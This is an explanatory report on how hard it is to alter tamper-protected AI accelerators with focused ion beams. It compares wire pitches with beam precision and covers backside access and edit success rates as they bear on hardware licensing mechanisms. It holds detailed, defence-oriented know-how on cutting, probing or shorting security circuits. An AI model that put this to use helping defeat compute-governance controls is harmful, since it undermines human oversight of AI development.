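# How hard it is to alter a protected chip: ion-beam editing, coarse short circuits and security circuits spread across the die

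## How a chip is built and what it means to tamper with it

A protected chip is an integrated circuit with extra circuitry meant to stop the person holding it from reading its secrets or changing what it does. Bank cards and games consoles have had such protection for decades. More recently, researchers have proposed it for AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI models, so that a government or manufacturer could limit what a buyer does with them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes one such scheme, offline licensing, in which an accelerator operates only while it has a licence. The buyer keeps the chip for years and can take it to a laboratory, so the licence can be enforced only as far as the chip resists physical alteration.

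Some proposals scatter many small security blocks among the computing circuits. Each block lets a nearby part of the chip work only while the block holds a valid authorisation. This is meant to make the protection impossible to remove without wrecking the chip. Whether it would do so depends largely on the sizes involved.

### The layers, from the outside in

An accelerator is sold as a package, a flat assembly several centimetres across with electrical contacts on one face and a surface for cooling on the other. The package contains one or more dies, the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits. The largest dies measure about 26 by 33 millimetres. In current accelerators, several dies and stacks of memory often sit side by side on an interposer, a thin slab of wiring that links them.

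Solder bumps join the die to whatever lies beneath it. A conventional bump is about 100 micrometres wide, roughly the thickness of a sheet of paper; the smaller bumps between a die and an interposer are a few tens of micrometres. In the usual arrangement the die lies face down on its bumps, so that the front side, which carries the wiring, points towards the circuit board and the back side, which is bare silicon, points towards the cooler. Past the bumps comes a protective layer of hard insulator, one to a few micrometres thick, with an opening for each bump. (These are rounded industry values, and products differ.)

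The wiring comes next, in a stack of metal layers separated by insulator and about ten micrometres deep in all. Kelleher (2021), in a presentation for Intel, labelled such a stack from the bump through two thick metal layers and down a numbered series to M0, the layer nearest the transistors. The thick wires carry power across the die with little loss, and the thin ones connect transistors that are close together. Engineers describe wiring by its pitch, the distance from the centre of one wire to the centre of the next. Lecture notes by Baas show that even in older chips with eight metal layers, pitch and thickness grew steadily towards the top, where the wires had four times the pitch of those in the middle. In a current stack, the top wires have pitches of one to several micrometres, which can be more than a hundred times the pitch at the bottom.

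Intel 4, a manufacturing process introduced in 2022, shows what the lower end looks like. Intel's conference paper, *Intel 4 CMOS Technology Featuring Advanced FinFET Transistors*, gives a minimum metal pitch of 30 nanometres and 16 metal layers. WikiChip Fuse's *A Look At Intel 4 Process Technology* lists 18 layers, two of them thick, so Intel's count presumably leaves out the thick pair. The next few layers are coarser. According to James, a chip analyst at TechInsights, M1 and M3 have a pitch of 50 nanometres, the same as the transistor gates, and M2 and M4 have a pitch of 45 nanometres, one and a half times that of M0. So a signal is a noticeably larger target even one layer up.

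The transistors lie beneath M0 in a layer well under a micrometre thick. Everything below them is bulk silicon, which supports the circuit and carries away heat. The bulk silicon is about 775 micrometres thick on a full-thickness wafer and thinner where the manufacturer has ground it down.

That last layer is changing as manufacturers begin to move the power wiring to the back of the die, a method called backside power delivery. Intel (2024) notes that every chip since the first integrated circuit had its wires on top of the transistors. Intel (2026) describes metal layers on the back that feed the transistors directly. For Intel's 18A process, Wccftech lists 10 to 16 metal layers on the front and "3ML+3ML" on the back. Other manufacturers are following more slowly. Jones (2025), in *IEDM 2025*, expected Samsung to adopt the method in 2026 and TSMC, the largest contract manufacturer, to leave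 it out of its 2 nm processes and start with a later one called A16. In April 2026, TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026) reported that TSMC's 2 nm process had been in mass production since the last quarter of 2025 and that A16 was still to come. An assessor therefore has to establish whether a die has power wiring on its back before drawing conclusions from that side.

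### Why "3 nm" is not the size of anything

Manufacturers sell each generation of their process under a node name such as "5 nm", but the name doesn't give the size of the features an attacker has to hit. *The Node Is Nonsense*, by the journalist Samuel Moore, explains that for a long time the number matched both the length of a transistor's gate and half the pitch of the wires. In the mid-1990s gates began to shrink faster than wires, so that the "130 nm" node had gates of 70 nanometres. By 2011 Intel's "22 nm" chips had 26-nanometre gates and wires with a half-pitch of 40 nanometres. Paolo Gargini, who chairs the industry's planning exercise, told Moore that the number "had by then absolutely no meaning". The planning document, IRDS's *More Moore* (2020), acknowledges that manufacturers have reached no consensus on naming. TechInsights' *Nanometer Nonsense* criticises the relabelling of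 a 5 nm process as 4 nm without any increase in how many transistors fit on the chip.

Pitches are the useful numbers to look up. *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* (WikiChip Fuse, 2023) gives them for N3E, the main version of TSMC's 3 nm process, and *Intel details 18A process technology* (Tom's Hardware) compares several Intel generations.

| Process | Gate pitch (nm) | Finest metal pitch (nm) | Source |
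|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 7 | 54 or 60 | 40 | Tom's Hardware |
| "5 nm" (roadmap projection, 2020) | 48 | 36 | Moore |
| Intel 4 | 50 | 30 | Tom's Hardware |
| TSMC N3E ("3 nm") | 48 | 23 | WikiChip Fuse |
| Intel 18A | 50 | 32 | Tom's Hardware |
| TSMC "2 nm" | not in its paper | not in its paper | Jones |

The row for 18A is odd because its finest wires repeat every 32 nanometres, which is wider than on Intel 4, two generations earlier. The name suggests a much smaller 18 ångströms, or 1.8 nanometres. The wider spacing comes from backside power. Semiconductor Engineering's *VLSI 2026* explains that once the power lines leave the lowest front-side layers, the remaining wires no longer need to be so close together. AnandTech's *Intel Details PowerVia Chipmaking Tech* reported the same effect on an Intel test process in 2023, where the finest pitch went from 30 to 36 nanometres. A newer chip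 can therefore have slightly bigger wires for an attacker to target than an older one.

TSMC's 2 nm process, in the last row, is in mass production, but Jones found no pitches in the paper that introduced it, so an assessor must get them from the chip's designer or from someone who has taken a chip apart. A defender also can't count on wires continuing to shrink, because IRDS projected that gate pitch would level off at 38 nanometres and transistor channel length at about 12 nanometres.

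### Reading, cutting, joining and shorting

Tampering with a chip takes different tools and skills from tampering with the circuit board around it. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on boards by Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, puts the features of a board at a hundred to a million times the size of those on a chip. The tools for altering a board are correspondingly cheap, but a soldering iron is far too coarse to work on a 30-nanometre wire inside a chip.

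The usual tool for work at that scale is the focused ion beam (FIB), which images, removes and deposits material with a narrow beam of ions. *An Introduction to the FIB (Focused Ion Beam)* (2025) explains why chip makers own FIBs. Wiring mistakes survive even careful checking, and a circuit edit, which changes the wires of a finished chip, lets the maker test a correction weeks or months before new silicon arrives.

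An attacker can do four things with a wire, and they differ a great deal in how exact the work has to be.

Probing a wire means making contact with it to read its signal, though a probe can also force a signal onto it. The contact must touch only that wire and leave it working, since a severed wire has no signal to read. A signal usually runs some distance and may rise through several layers, so the attacker can look for the spot where the wire is widest or least covered. Shi, Asadizanjani and colleagues caution in *A Layout-driven Framework to Assess Vulnerability of ICs to Microprobing Attacks* (2016) that the hole in a real attack will probably be larger than ideal geometry suggests, because the probe needs room for a reliable connection.

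Cutting is easier to put a number on. Suppose wires and gaps are equally wide, so that each takes up half the pitch $p$. A clean cut must remove the whole width of one wire, $p/2$, and stop before either neighbour, which leaves at most $3p/2$ to work in. The most forgiving choice is a cut of width $p$, and its centre may then stray by no more than

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(p - \frac{p}{2}\right) = \frac{p}{4}$$

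to either side before it leaves part of the wire standing or bites into the next one. On the finest layer of N3E, where $p$ is 23 nanometres, that is a little under 6 nanometres. On a thick upper wire with a pitch of 4 micrometres it is a whole micrometre. The tolerance applies only across the wire. Along its length the attacker can cut anywhere that disconnects the right part of the circuit. Real holes taper and have to pass through the layers above, so the figure is a best case for the attacker.

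Joining two wires is harder than cutting one. The attacker has to expose both wires, which takes two accurate openings instead of one, and then lay a conductor between them that touches nothing else. The new connection also has to carry the signal well enough to meet the circuit's timing requirements, and accelerators run at gigahertz clock speeds. Unlike cutting, joining lets the attacker replace a missing signal with a chosen one, or tie a wire to a supply line so that it holds the same value permanently.

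Shorting many wires at once requires much less precision. A patch of metal one micrometre across, laid over the finest wires of N3E, would span about 43 of them, and the attacker wouldn't need to know which was which. Precision matters only at the edge of the patch, which must stop before it reaches circuits that have to survive. But the attacker can't choose the result. When the shorted wires carry opposite values, the effect depends on the circuit's design. The circuit may freeze in a state that happens to grant permission, freeze in one that denies it, or draw enough current to damage itself. The finest wires also lie beneath all the others, so the attacker must get through the layers above to make even a crude short.

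Whether an attacker needs nanometre precision therefore depends on the action and the layer. If the signal that grants permission also travels on a thick upper wire, an attacker can target it there, and the 23-nanometre pitch at the bottom protects very little.

### One chip or every chip

According to O'Gara and colleagues, an adversary might tamper with a chip to alter or bypass its function, or to copy a private key and use it to report false information. These two attacks have almost opposite requirements, though people often call both a "hack".

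An attacker who wants a secret stored on a chip can destroy the chip to get it. The attack can take months, and the attacker can ruin other samples while learning the layout. If every chip of a model holds the same key, extracting it once compromises them all. Designers can limit the damage by giving each chip its own key, so that one extraction compromises only one chip, and by making keys expire. Shi and colleagues point out that sensitive information loses its value with time, so a long enough delay defeats even an attacker with unlimited resources.

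An attacker who wants to physically change how chips behave must repeat the work on each one, because an edit to one die does nothing to the others. Each chip must also still be able to do the computing that made it worth having. Suppose the work took one day per chip on one machine. That is trivial for a thief after a shared key, but the owner of 10,000 accelerators would need 27 years of machine time, or 27 machines for a year, before counting the chips that don't survive. Time helps the defender less here than it does with secrets, because an altered chip stays altered, and O'Gara and colleagues assume a working life of around three years for an accelerator.

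An attacker may also have more to gain from tampering with an accelerator than with earlier protected devices. Harrison and colleagues report that Microsoft didn't worry about tampering inside the chip when it designed the Xbox One console, reasoning that such an attack costs more than several video games. That was sensible for a console, but an accelerator sells for tens of thousands of dollars, and a cluster of them may be worth much more to its owner than the purchase price.

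If one chip holds a secret that would let whoever extracts it forge authorisations for the others, an attacker who extracts it can change the behaviour of the whole fleet without editing the other chips. An assessor should check early whether such a secret exists, because if it does, the number of edits needed per chip doesn't measure how hard the fleet is to alter.

### Resistance, evidence and response

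O'Gara and colleagues distinguish several kinds of protection. Tamper resistance makes tampering too expensive for some relevant attackers, but not all. They call a measure "tamper-proof" only if it defeats every relevant attacker. Tamper evidence lets an inspector notice quickly and cheaply that an attack has happened, but does not prevent it. Tamper response is what a device does once it detects an attack, such as deleting its keys.

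Tamper resistance on this definition is relative to an attacker's budget, so the claim that a chip is tamper-resistant can't be checked unless it specifies that budget. For an attack on behaviour, the relevant budget is the money and time needed per chip, multiplied by the number of chips. Tamper evidence is useful only if an inspector can examine the chip, and an owner who intends to break the rules may never allow an inspection. Tamper response depends on detecting the attack, and O'Gara and colleagues point out that electronic safeguards may stop working when the device has no power, which is when an attacker would prefer to operate. Tamper response can also disrupt normal use. An enclosure that very occasionally shuts down an accelerator by mistake is tolerable on one machine but an operational problem in a cluster of thousands.

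Most of what engineers know about these measures comes from low-power smart cards and microcontrollers. Accelerators draw hundreds of watts and spread their circuits over several dies in one package, and O'Gara and colleagues judge that the existing techniques have not been tested extensively on such chips. A shield that failed on a smart card may work better on an accelerator, while one that worked may make the accelerator impossible to cool.

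### The question for AI accelerators

Nobody disputes that a well-equipped laboratory can alter some wires on some chips, since manufacturers do so routinely on their own products. The open question is whether an attacker can disable protection that is spread through an AI accelerator, on thousands of chips, and still have working accelerators at the end. It breaks down into smaller questions, which are best taken in this order because the later ones depend on the earlier:

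1. How does the precision of ion-beam tools compare with the size of the wiring?
2. Which side of the die can the attacker reach?
3. Can the attacker avoid a shield over the wiring?
4. Does a coarse short circuit unlock the chip, or lock it?
5. How many edits does each chip need when the security circuits are spread across it?
6. Is there an attack that needs no editing at all, and would an enclosure stop it?
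7. How difficult is the whole attack for a given attacker, and what test would show that the rating is wrong?

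## Comparing the precision of ion-beam tools with the size of the wiring

To cut one wire on the finest layer of TSMC's N3E process, an attacker must hit within a little under 6 nanometres of its centre. *Semiconductor circuit edit and circuit prototyping*, a Thermo Fisher Scientific product page, lists an image resolution of 2.5 nanometres for the company's newer circuit-edit machine and 3.5 nanometres for the older one. Both figures are smaller than the allowed error, but they measure only how sharp a picture the machine takes, so they don't show that the cut is feasible. The page gives no size for the smallest cut. Where engineers have published both the image resolution and the cut size for a tool, the cut is several times to more than twenty times wider than the resolution.

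### Why the hole is wider than the beam

A FIB scans ions across the surface of the chip. The impacts knock out electrons, which the machine collects to build an image, and they also knock out atoms, which is how the beam digs. Imaging uses a lighter dose than digging, but it still removes some atoms, so it always damages the chip slightly.

Resolution also has more than one definition. Livengood, Tan and colleagues (2013), in *Chemical Assisted Etching with Ne+ & He+ Ion Microscope*, credit neon beams with 1 to 2 nanometres by the "35-65" method. This takes the distance over which the signal rises from 35 to 65 per cent of its full height as the beam crosses a sharp edge. If the beam has an ideal bell-shaped profile with standard deviation $\sigma$, that distance is

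$$d_{35\text{-}65} = 2 \times 0.385\,\sigma \approx 0.77\,\sigma .$$

The same beam is about $2.35\,\sigma$ wide at half its peak intensity, three times the resolution found by this method. A beam with a resolution of 1 to 2 nanometres is therefore 3 to 6 nanometres wide, and half of its ions land outside a circle of that diameter. Real beams also have faint tails that reach further than a bell curve would. The tails hardly show in a quick image, but an edit needs a much larger dose, so the stray ions wear away material beside the target.

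Collisions within the solid widen the hole further. Each ion that enters sets off a cascade of collisions that ejects atoms from an area larger than the point of impact. Some of these atoms settle again on the walls of the hole. In *Neon GFIS Nanomachining Applications* (2011), Tan, Livengood and colleagues concluded that several things mattered besides the size of the beam, including the distribution of ions within it, the sideways spread of the dislodged atoms and the damage below the surface.

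Livengood and colleagues report neon holes as small as 25 nanometres across, 12 to 25 times the resolution they give for neon. For gallium, the usual ion, the best comparison comes from *Focused Ion Beam Circuit Edit*, a 2011 paper by Livengood, Tan and colleagues. They reported beams of just under 7 nanometres and expected edits on Intel's coming 22 nm process to need holes of about 70 nanometres. If that tenfold ratio still held, a 2.5-nanometre gallium machine would make holes of about 25 nanometres. This is only an extrapolation, and the 7- and 2.5-nanometre figures may not measure the beam in the same way.

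The same 2011 paper shows that the holes in Intel's own edits had shrunk along with the chips' features, from about 350 nanometres on the 65 nm process to 120 on the 32 nm process. Intel's 22 nm chips had a metal pitch of 80 nanometres (twice the 40-nanometre half-pitch that Moore gives), so a 70-nanometre hole was slightly narrower than the pitch. To keep the same proportion on N3E's finest layer, the hole would have to be 20 nanometres wide.

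### Damage, drift, depth and knowing when to stop

Even a hole that misses every neighbouring wire may harm the transistors near it. Tan, Hallstein and colleagues measured this effect in 2016 on a 22 nm Intel chip (*GFIS in Semiconductor Applications*). They used a ring oscillator, a loop of seven logic stages whose speed depends on the condition of its transistors, and exposed the chip to a neon beam 15 nanometres from the transistors. A low-energy neon beam slowed the oscillator by 0.5 per cent, while a stronger neon beam and a conventional gallium beam each slowed it by 1.5 per cent.

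Such losses matter more to a manufacturer testing whether a corrected design meets its timing than to an attacker, for whom an accelerator that runs a few per cent slower is still valuable. A defender shouldn't assume that the damage from a careful edit will ruin the chip.

However, newer transistors may be more fragile. In an interview for *Circuit Editing Evolves to Meet Semiconductor Needs* (Wong, 2022), David Akerson of Thermo Fisher said that the change to FinFETs, in which the transistor channel is an upright fin, had made performance easier to disturb. He expected more difficulty with gate-all-around transistors, which follow FinFETs, because they are denser and sit within a deeper structure. His company markets a machine as the remedy, so he had an interest in stressing the problem, but the physical reasoning is plausible.

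Drift is the slow movement of the beam relative to the chip as parts of the machine warm, cool or charge up. Livengood and colleagues wrote in 2011 that future tools would have to hold it below 2 to 3 nanometres per minute. At that rate, uncorrected drift would use up the whole sideways tolerance on N3E's finest layer in two to three minutes. The operator can take new images to correct the position, but this causes more damage. In *Meeting Current and Future Challenges on Advanced Circuit Edit Technologies* (2024), Thermo Fisher engineers Vaghayenegar, Buxbaum and colleagues still called drift correction "extremely important" for accurate placement.

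Depth also limits precision, because a deep, narrow hole traps the material that the beam dislodges and lets few electrons escape from the bottom to form an image. EAG Laboratories' *Single digit nm Circuit Edit* (2020), a marketing note from a commercial laboratory, gives the smallest possible hole as 100 by 100 nanometres, with an aspect ratio (depth divided by width) of 20 to 1. Such a hole is 2 micrometres deep, but the wiring on the front of a chip is about 10 micrometres deep. At the same ratio, a straight hole from the top to the lowest layer would have to be 500 nanometres wide, and it would destroy every wire in its path. A hole that tapers can be narrower at the bottom, but it removes more of the wiring above. From the back, the distance is only 300 to 600 nanometres once most of the silicon is gone, according to Livengood and colleagues, so the difficulty depends heavily on which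 side an attacker can reach.

The operator also has to know when the beam has reached the right depth. For 32 nm and 22 nm chips, Livengood and colleagues wanted to stop within 20 nanometres of it. Their 2013 paper explains that a hole that stops too early gives a poor connection, and that misjudging the layer can short the target to another signal. The operator judges depth from changes in the image as the beam passes from one material to the next. A finer beam makes this harder because it usually carries fewer ions, which release fewer electrons to form the image. Höflich, Hobler and colleagues (2023) explain in *Roadmap for focused ion beam technologies* that high-current sources tend to produce ions with a wide range of energies, which the lenses can't bring to a single focus, so a source that digs quickly is difficult to make precise.

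### Gallium, neon and helium

Gallium is still the most widely used ion, according to Höflich and colleagues, because a gallium source is bright and stable. The source is a needle wetted with liquid metal, and Thermo Fisher gives a lifetime of 1,000 hours for the one in its older machine. Helium and neon beams come from a cold needle that ends in three atoms. This source produces the brightest beams so far, and therefore the highest resolution, but the user has to form the three-atom tip, which typically lasts between a few days and a few weeks.

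Helium makes the sharpest images. Waqas Ali and colleagues at Intel measured a resolution of 0.54 nanometres for helium and 2.45 for neon on a sheet of graphene (AVS, *Advanced Ion Microscopy Poster Session*, 2018). But helium is close to useless for digging into a chip, because its ions are so light that they dislodge few atoms. Livengood and colleagues calculated in 2013 that neon removes common chip materials about 50 times faster than helium and about 2.5 times slower than gallium. At equal beam current, a hole that took gallium one minute would take neon two and a half minutes and helium about two hours. Helium ions also disturb a relatively large volume of material, which makes them a poor choice for digging next to a transistor.

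Neon is the most serious alternative to gallium. In 2016, Tan and colleagues used it to separate two neighbouring contacts in a thin slice of a 14 nm Intel wafer. The cut was 14 nanometres wide at its narrowest and 380 nanometres deep, an aspect ratio of 27 to 1. Comparable gallium cuts were about twice as wide, caused more damage at the sides and left metal in the slice. A year earlier, Tan, Hallstein and colleagues had used neon to dig through the back of a 22 nm chip and stop at the transistor fins. Their paper, *Exploring Neon GFIS Nano-Machining Applications in Circuit Edit*, also reports that neon and its source have limitations for this work.

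Caesium ion beams are newer. The company zeroK NanoTech cools caesium atoms with lasers before ionising them, so the ions start with almost no random motion and focus into a small spot. In 2022, Steele, Schwarzkopf and Knuffman, who work for zeroK, reported a spot of about 2.1 nanometres. In their 2024 paper, *High-Resolution FIB and SIMS with a Cesium Low Temperature Ion Source*, they said that caesium mills smaller structures than gallium, though this is a maker's claim about its own product.

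| Ion | Reported resolution or spot size (nm) | Removal speed at equal current (gallium = 1) | Reported effect on nearby circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | 2.5 (Thermo Fisher Scientific) | 1 | 1.5% slower; leaves metal behind (Tan and colleagues) |
| Neon | 2.45 (AVS) | 0.4 | 0.5% to 1.5% slower (Tan and colleagues) |
| Helium | 0.54 (AVS) | 0.008 | Disturbs a large volume (Livengood and colleagues) |
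| Caesium | 2.1 (Steele and colleagues) | no direct comparison | See the Intel tests below |

The values in the second column come from different tests, so small differences between them mean nothing. Helium has by far the best resolution in the table but is the least able to edit a chip. Neon's measured resolution is about the same as the figure Thermo Fisher gives for its newest gallium machine. Neon's advantage was a narrower, cleaner cut. The published evidence for it comes largely from Intel's engineers, sometimes writing with staff of Zeiss, which sells the neon machine.

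### The gap that Intel measured in 2014

In the best-known comparison of beams and chips, *Circuit Edit Nanomachining Study using Ne+ & He+ Focused Ion Beam*, Livengood and Tan (2014) wrote that the smallest features of integrated circuits had shrunk from 500 to 14 nanometres, a factor of 36, while gallium beams had improved only about sixfold. As a result, the range of edits engineers could complete had been narrowing for several generations.

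In another Intel abstract, *Cs Ion Coldbeam Suitability for Circuit Edit and Additional Nanomachining Applications*, Greenzweig, Livengood and colleagues say that FIB resolution must improve by more than a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, or 41 per cent, with every two-year generation of chips. Going from 500 to 14 nanometres takes about ten such steps, so a sixfold gain over the same range is only about 19 per cent per step.

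The factor of 36 overstates how much the wires had shrunk because it is based on node names. Measured by half-pitch, the wires shrank only about 12-fold between the 500 nm generation and Intel's "22 nm" chips, compared with 23-fold by node name. They still shrank faster than the beams improved, but the difference is much smaller than the node names suggest.

The 2014 figures also don't measure today's gap between beam precision and wire spacing. Intel's finest wires are no closer together on 18A than on Intel 4, and tool makers have had more than a decade to improve their beams. An assessor can cite the figures to explain why engineers became pessimistic about gallium, but not to support a claim that a 2026 chip is out of reach of ion-beam editing.

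### What laboratories have edited at 7 nm and below

Some claim that common gallium tools can't edit features below 7 nm on recent chips, while others claim that commercial laboratories already edit chips at "single digit" nodes. These claims don't necessarily conflict, because the evidence for each concerns different things.

The pessimistic claim rests mostly on papers by Intel engineers. Ali and colleagues wrote in 2018 that it was becoming "highly challenging" to meet every need of circuit editing with gallium. Greenzweig and colleagues reported in 2019 that circuit editing had been losing critical capability on Intel's 10 nm and 7 nm processes, in milling sharpness, image resolution and the strength of the signal that operators use to align the beam and judge depth. (Intel later renamed its 7 nm process Intel 4, so the finest wires in question have a pitch of 30 nanometres.) These engineers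 are credible because they edited chips for a living and had access to the layouts, but they were also making the case for new ion sources. They described a loss of capability and did not say that editing such a chip was impossible.

In the same abstract they reported the first successful edits with a caesium beam, on 10 nm Intel processors, and found that caesium did no significant harm to 14 nm transistors. The laboratory had fitted the new source to an older FIB machine. So by 2019 at least one method could overcome gallium's limits on chips of that generation, although the abstract doesn't say how many edits the team attempted.

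Gallium beams have also been used successfully at 7 nm. In *Influence of Dose Delivery of Low-Beam Energy STI Exposure on FinFET Devices* (2020), Wong, Sidorov and colleagues used one to expose the insulation beside working 7 nm transistors, with "virtually no impact" on how the device functioned. The team came from Thermo Fisher and Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip design company. Exposing that insulation only prepares the chip for an edit, but it brings the beam close to the most delicate parts. *Electrical characterization of circuit edit workflow using high and low energy FIB* (2022) reported a complete gallium edit on a 7 nm process, with only minor shifts in the electrical behaviour of test devices.

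The "single digit" claim comes from EAG Laboratories. In a promotional note, the company says it has successfully edited circuits "at the 7nm scale", although it says many experts consider circuit editing infeasible below 20 nm. The details narrow the claim considerably. The customers were in the research and development phase, so they owned the designs. EAG says its edits typically use the designer's layout files to find features below the surface. It also says edits are possible on any node if the operator can find an area with suitable geometry and clearance.

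That proviso largely determines which wires a laboratory can edit. The finest wires in processes sold as 7 nm have a pitch of about 40 nanometres. The smallest hole listed in EAG's note is 100 nanometres wide, so it would hit about three neighbouring wires on the densest layer. Either EAG can now make smaller holes (parts of the note describe 20 nm as advanced and may be older than 2020), or it works where wires are wider or further apart. EAG doesn't say which layers it edited. Read literally, "single digit" refers to the name of the manufacturing process, so an edit to a wide upper wire on a 7 nm chip would also count.

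There is little public evidence about edits below 7 nm. Vaghayenegar and colleagues said in 2024 that new ways of working with very weak beams met the demands of "3 and 5nm products" with minimal loss of device performance. This is the maker's own claim, and the published abstract doesn't identify a chip or wire or give the number of attempts. Customers' work provides some support. ASM International's *FIB Circuit Analysis and Edit* (2023), a conference programme, lists a talk on methods for advanced circuit edits whose first author worked for the chip designer Broadcom, and another in which Samsung engineers in Texas used FIB edits to isolate defects in "advanced nodes". Vaghayenegar and colleagues cite the Broadcom work in support of their claim. Large chip companies probably wouldn't keep refining the technique if it had stopped working for them. In November 2025 the tutorial *An Introduction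 to the FIB (Focused Ion Beam)* still presented it as an established way to rewire copper, remove transistors or change their characteristics, on finished modules as well as on pieces of wafer. According to the tutorial, for many basic changes the edited chips work essentially as the redesigned product will.

Ion-beam editing is therefore possible on 5 nm and 3 nm chips, but a laboratory may not be able to edit every wire an attacker chooses. *Determining Optimal FIB Access Points using DFT-guided Simulation Data*, a conference talk from October 2026, explains that most high-performance chips with power wiring on the back will have more than ten metal layers on the front, with most local connections on the lowest. This layout severely limits where a FIB can open an unobstructed hole. The talk describes using the chip's own test data and simulation to search for workable spots.

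A company that edits its own chip has the layout files, so it knows where every wire runs and can move the edit to a convenient place. An outsider has to steal the layout or reconstruct it by taking apart sample chips, and then work within whatever clearance the designer left. The designer can make this harder by keeping the signals that grant permission on the densest layers, away from gaps, for their whole length.

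### One edit on an accelerator

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI accelerators, says that its Blackwell generation uses a custom TSMC process called 4NP. This process belongs to TSMC's 5 nm family, and Nvidia doesn't publish its wire pitches. The calculation below therefore assumes an accelerator made on TSMC's N3E process, whose finer 23-nanometre pitch makes the attacker's work harder. For the thick wires at the top of the chip, it assumes a typical pitch of 4 micrometres.

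The tolerance of a quarter of the pitch $p$ holds only for a tool that can make a cut exactly one pitch wide. More generally, a hole of width $h$ whose centre misses the wire's centre by $e$ severs the wire only if

$$\frac{h}{2} - e \ge \frac{p}{4}.$$

It spares both neighbours only if its far edge stops short of the next wire:

$$\frac{h}{2} + e < \frac{3p}{4}.$$

The table below assumes a hole of width $h = p$ where the tool can cut so narrowly, and otherwise the tool's smallest hole.

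| Smallest hole or cut | Where it comes from | Error allowed at 23 nm pitch | Error allowed at 4 µm pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 nm, gallium | EAG Laboratories' stated limit, 2020 | none; hits four or five wires | 1 µm |
| about 28 nm, gallium | thin slice of a 14 nm wafer, 2016 | about 3 nm | 1 µm |
| 25 nm, neon | holes in plain copper and glass, 2011 | about 5 nm | 1 µm |
| 14 nm, neon | thin slice of a 14 nm wafer, 2016 | just under 6 nm | 1 µm |

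Any working FIB can contact or cut the thick upper wire. The wire is 2 micrometres wide, twenty times the width of EAG's hole, so an attacker can open a window onto it and make contact without coming near its edge. Cutting it requires only a trench a few micrometres across.

EAG's hole is too wide to isolate a single wire on the finest layer. Even with perfect aim, a 100-nanometre hole needs a pitch of at least 67 nanometres to touch one wire and no other. The other three rows show that the width of the cut doesn't rule out a single-wire edit, even with gallium, but these are laboratory results under easy conditions. The slice was a fraction of a micrometre thick and didn't have to work afterwards. An attacker has to hit the same target at the bottom of a hole in a live chip, with 3 to 6 nanometres to spare for drift and misalignment together. Published results neither demonstrate this on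 a chip like N3E nor rule it out.

The attacker may not need a clean cut either. Hitting five wires may be acceptable if the neighbouring wires belong to the security circuit, or to a small part of the accelerator that its owner can do without. The 23-nanometre pitch therefore protects a wire only if the attacker needs its neighbours to keep working.

### Edit times and success rates

Published figures for how long an edit takes and how often it works are scarce, and the best of them don't concern advanced chips.

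| Source | Chip | Time | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenzweig and colleagues, 2019 | Intel 10 nm, caesium beam | not given in the abstract | "successful"; no rate |
| EAG Laboratories, 2020 | 7 nm, customers' own designs | "a matter of hours" | successful edits; no rate |
| *Electrical characterization of circuit edit workflow using high and low energy FIB*, 2022 | 7 nm, gallium beam | not given in the abstract | one case study; no rate |
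| Vaghayenegar and colleagues, 2024 | "3 and 5nm products" | not given in the abstract | no rate |

EAG's "matter of hours" comes from a sales comparison between editing a chip, for hundreds or thousands of dollars, and making new wafers, which takes 6 to 8 weeks and costs $5 million to $10 million. It is unclear whether the hours cover one cut or a whole modified chip, or whether they include planning. They can't include the months an outsider might spend reconstructing the layout. EAG also says it can repeat a proven edit on hundreds of chips. If so, much of the effort goes into the first chip, which is bad for a defender, but the company doesn't say how many chips it lost in the process or whether the repeated edits were at 7 nm.

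Even experts don't have a 100 per cent success rate, as Akerson (2023), writing from inside the industry, warned newcomers in *Fundamentals of Circuit Edit*. The only actual percentage comes from Novel, Demenev and Ferrario (2024), in *Research by Fondazione Bruno Kessler on Strategies to Improve the Yield*, who repaired custom chips and recovered about 90 per cent of the defective channels. They used a plasma FIB, a high-current machine whose source is less bright than gallium and so less suited to fine work. Their figure counts channels, not whole chips, and they were repairing their own design. Edits can therefore be dependable on a suitable target, but the same rate can't be assumed for the finest wires of an accelerator.

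More recent proceedings don't obviously supply the missing numbers. ASM International's *51st International Symposium for Testing and Failure Analysis* (2025) includes work on finding faults in chips below 5 nm, but its circuit-edit paper is about package-level wiring. The lack of numbers doesn't imply that success is rare, since companies have little reason to publish how often they ruin their own prototypes.

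A manufacturer's success rate wouldn't apply directly to an attacker, even if someone published it. A manufacturer needs the edited chip to behave like the redesigned product, often just long enough to test it. An attacker can accept a slower chip with some dead circuits, but wants it to run for years at hundreds of watts with a patch of deposited metal carrying a rerouted signal. That metal can be of poor quality. Greenzweig and colleagues found that three-quarters of the atoms in a conductor from an early, unoptimised caesium process were carbon. None of these studies reports how long an edited chip lasts under an accelerator's normal load.

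## Finding out which side of the chip is exposed

The ten micrometres of wiring on an accelerator protect its transistors only from attacks through that wiring. Most processors are mounted face down, an arrangement called flip-chip, which leaves only plain silicon between the cooler and the transistors. A shield in the upper metal layers then faces the circuit board and doesn't block an attack through the silicon. Miki, Nagata and colleagues (2020), in *Si-Backside Protection Circuits Against Physical Security Attacks on Flip-Chip Devices*, call this "a serious security hole".

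### What the open back offers

Silicon is opaque to visible light but transparent to infrared at wavelengths above about 1.1 micrometres, so an engineer can focus a laser on a transistor through the back of the chip and tell from the reflection whether it is switching. *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* (2020) explains that this kind of fault-finding moved to the back because the growing number of metal layers obstructed the front. The technique is equally useful to an attacker who wants to know which transistors belong to the security circuit. *Defense-in-Depth* (2019) says that a flip-chip die doesn't need polishing first. Mosavirik and Tajik write in *BackMon* that the attacker only needs to detach the heat sink.

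Reading a circuit with light doesn't change its wiring, but to make a permanent edit from the back, the attacker has to remove most of the silicon over the target and then use an ion beam. By Livengood and colleagues' figures, at most 600 nanometres of silicon remain for the beam to cut through. At EAG's aspect ratio of 20 to 1, a hole that deep could be as narrow as 30 nanometres, compared with about 500 from the front. From the back, the main limit is therefore the smallest hole the tool can make, rather than depth.

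An attacker coming from the back also reaches the layers in reverse order, starting with the transistors, then the finest wires, and finally the coarse wires. Keeping the permission signal on the densest layers therefore makes it harder to reach from the front but puts it closer to the back. The attacker would still have to pass between transistors to reach those wires, which are only 23 nanometres apart on TSMC's N3E. But disabling a transistor that drives the signal might work as well as cutting the wire, and N3E's gates are 48 nanometres apart, about twice the spacing of its finest wires.

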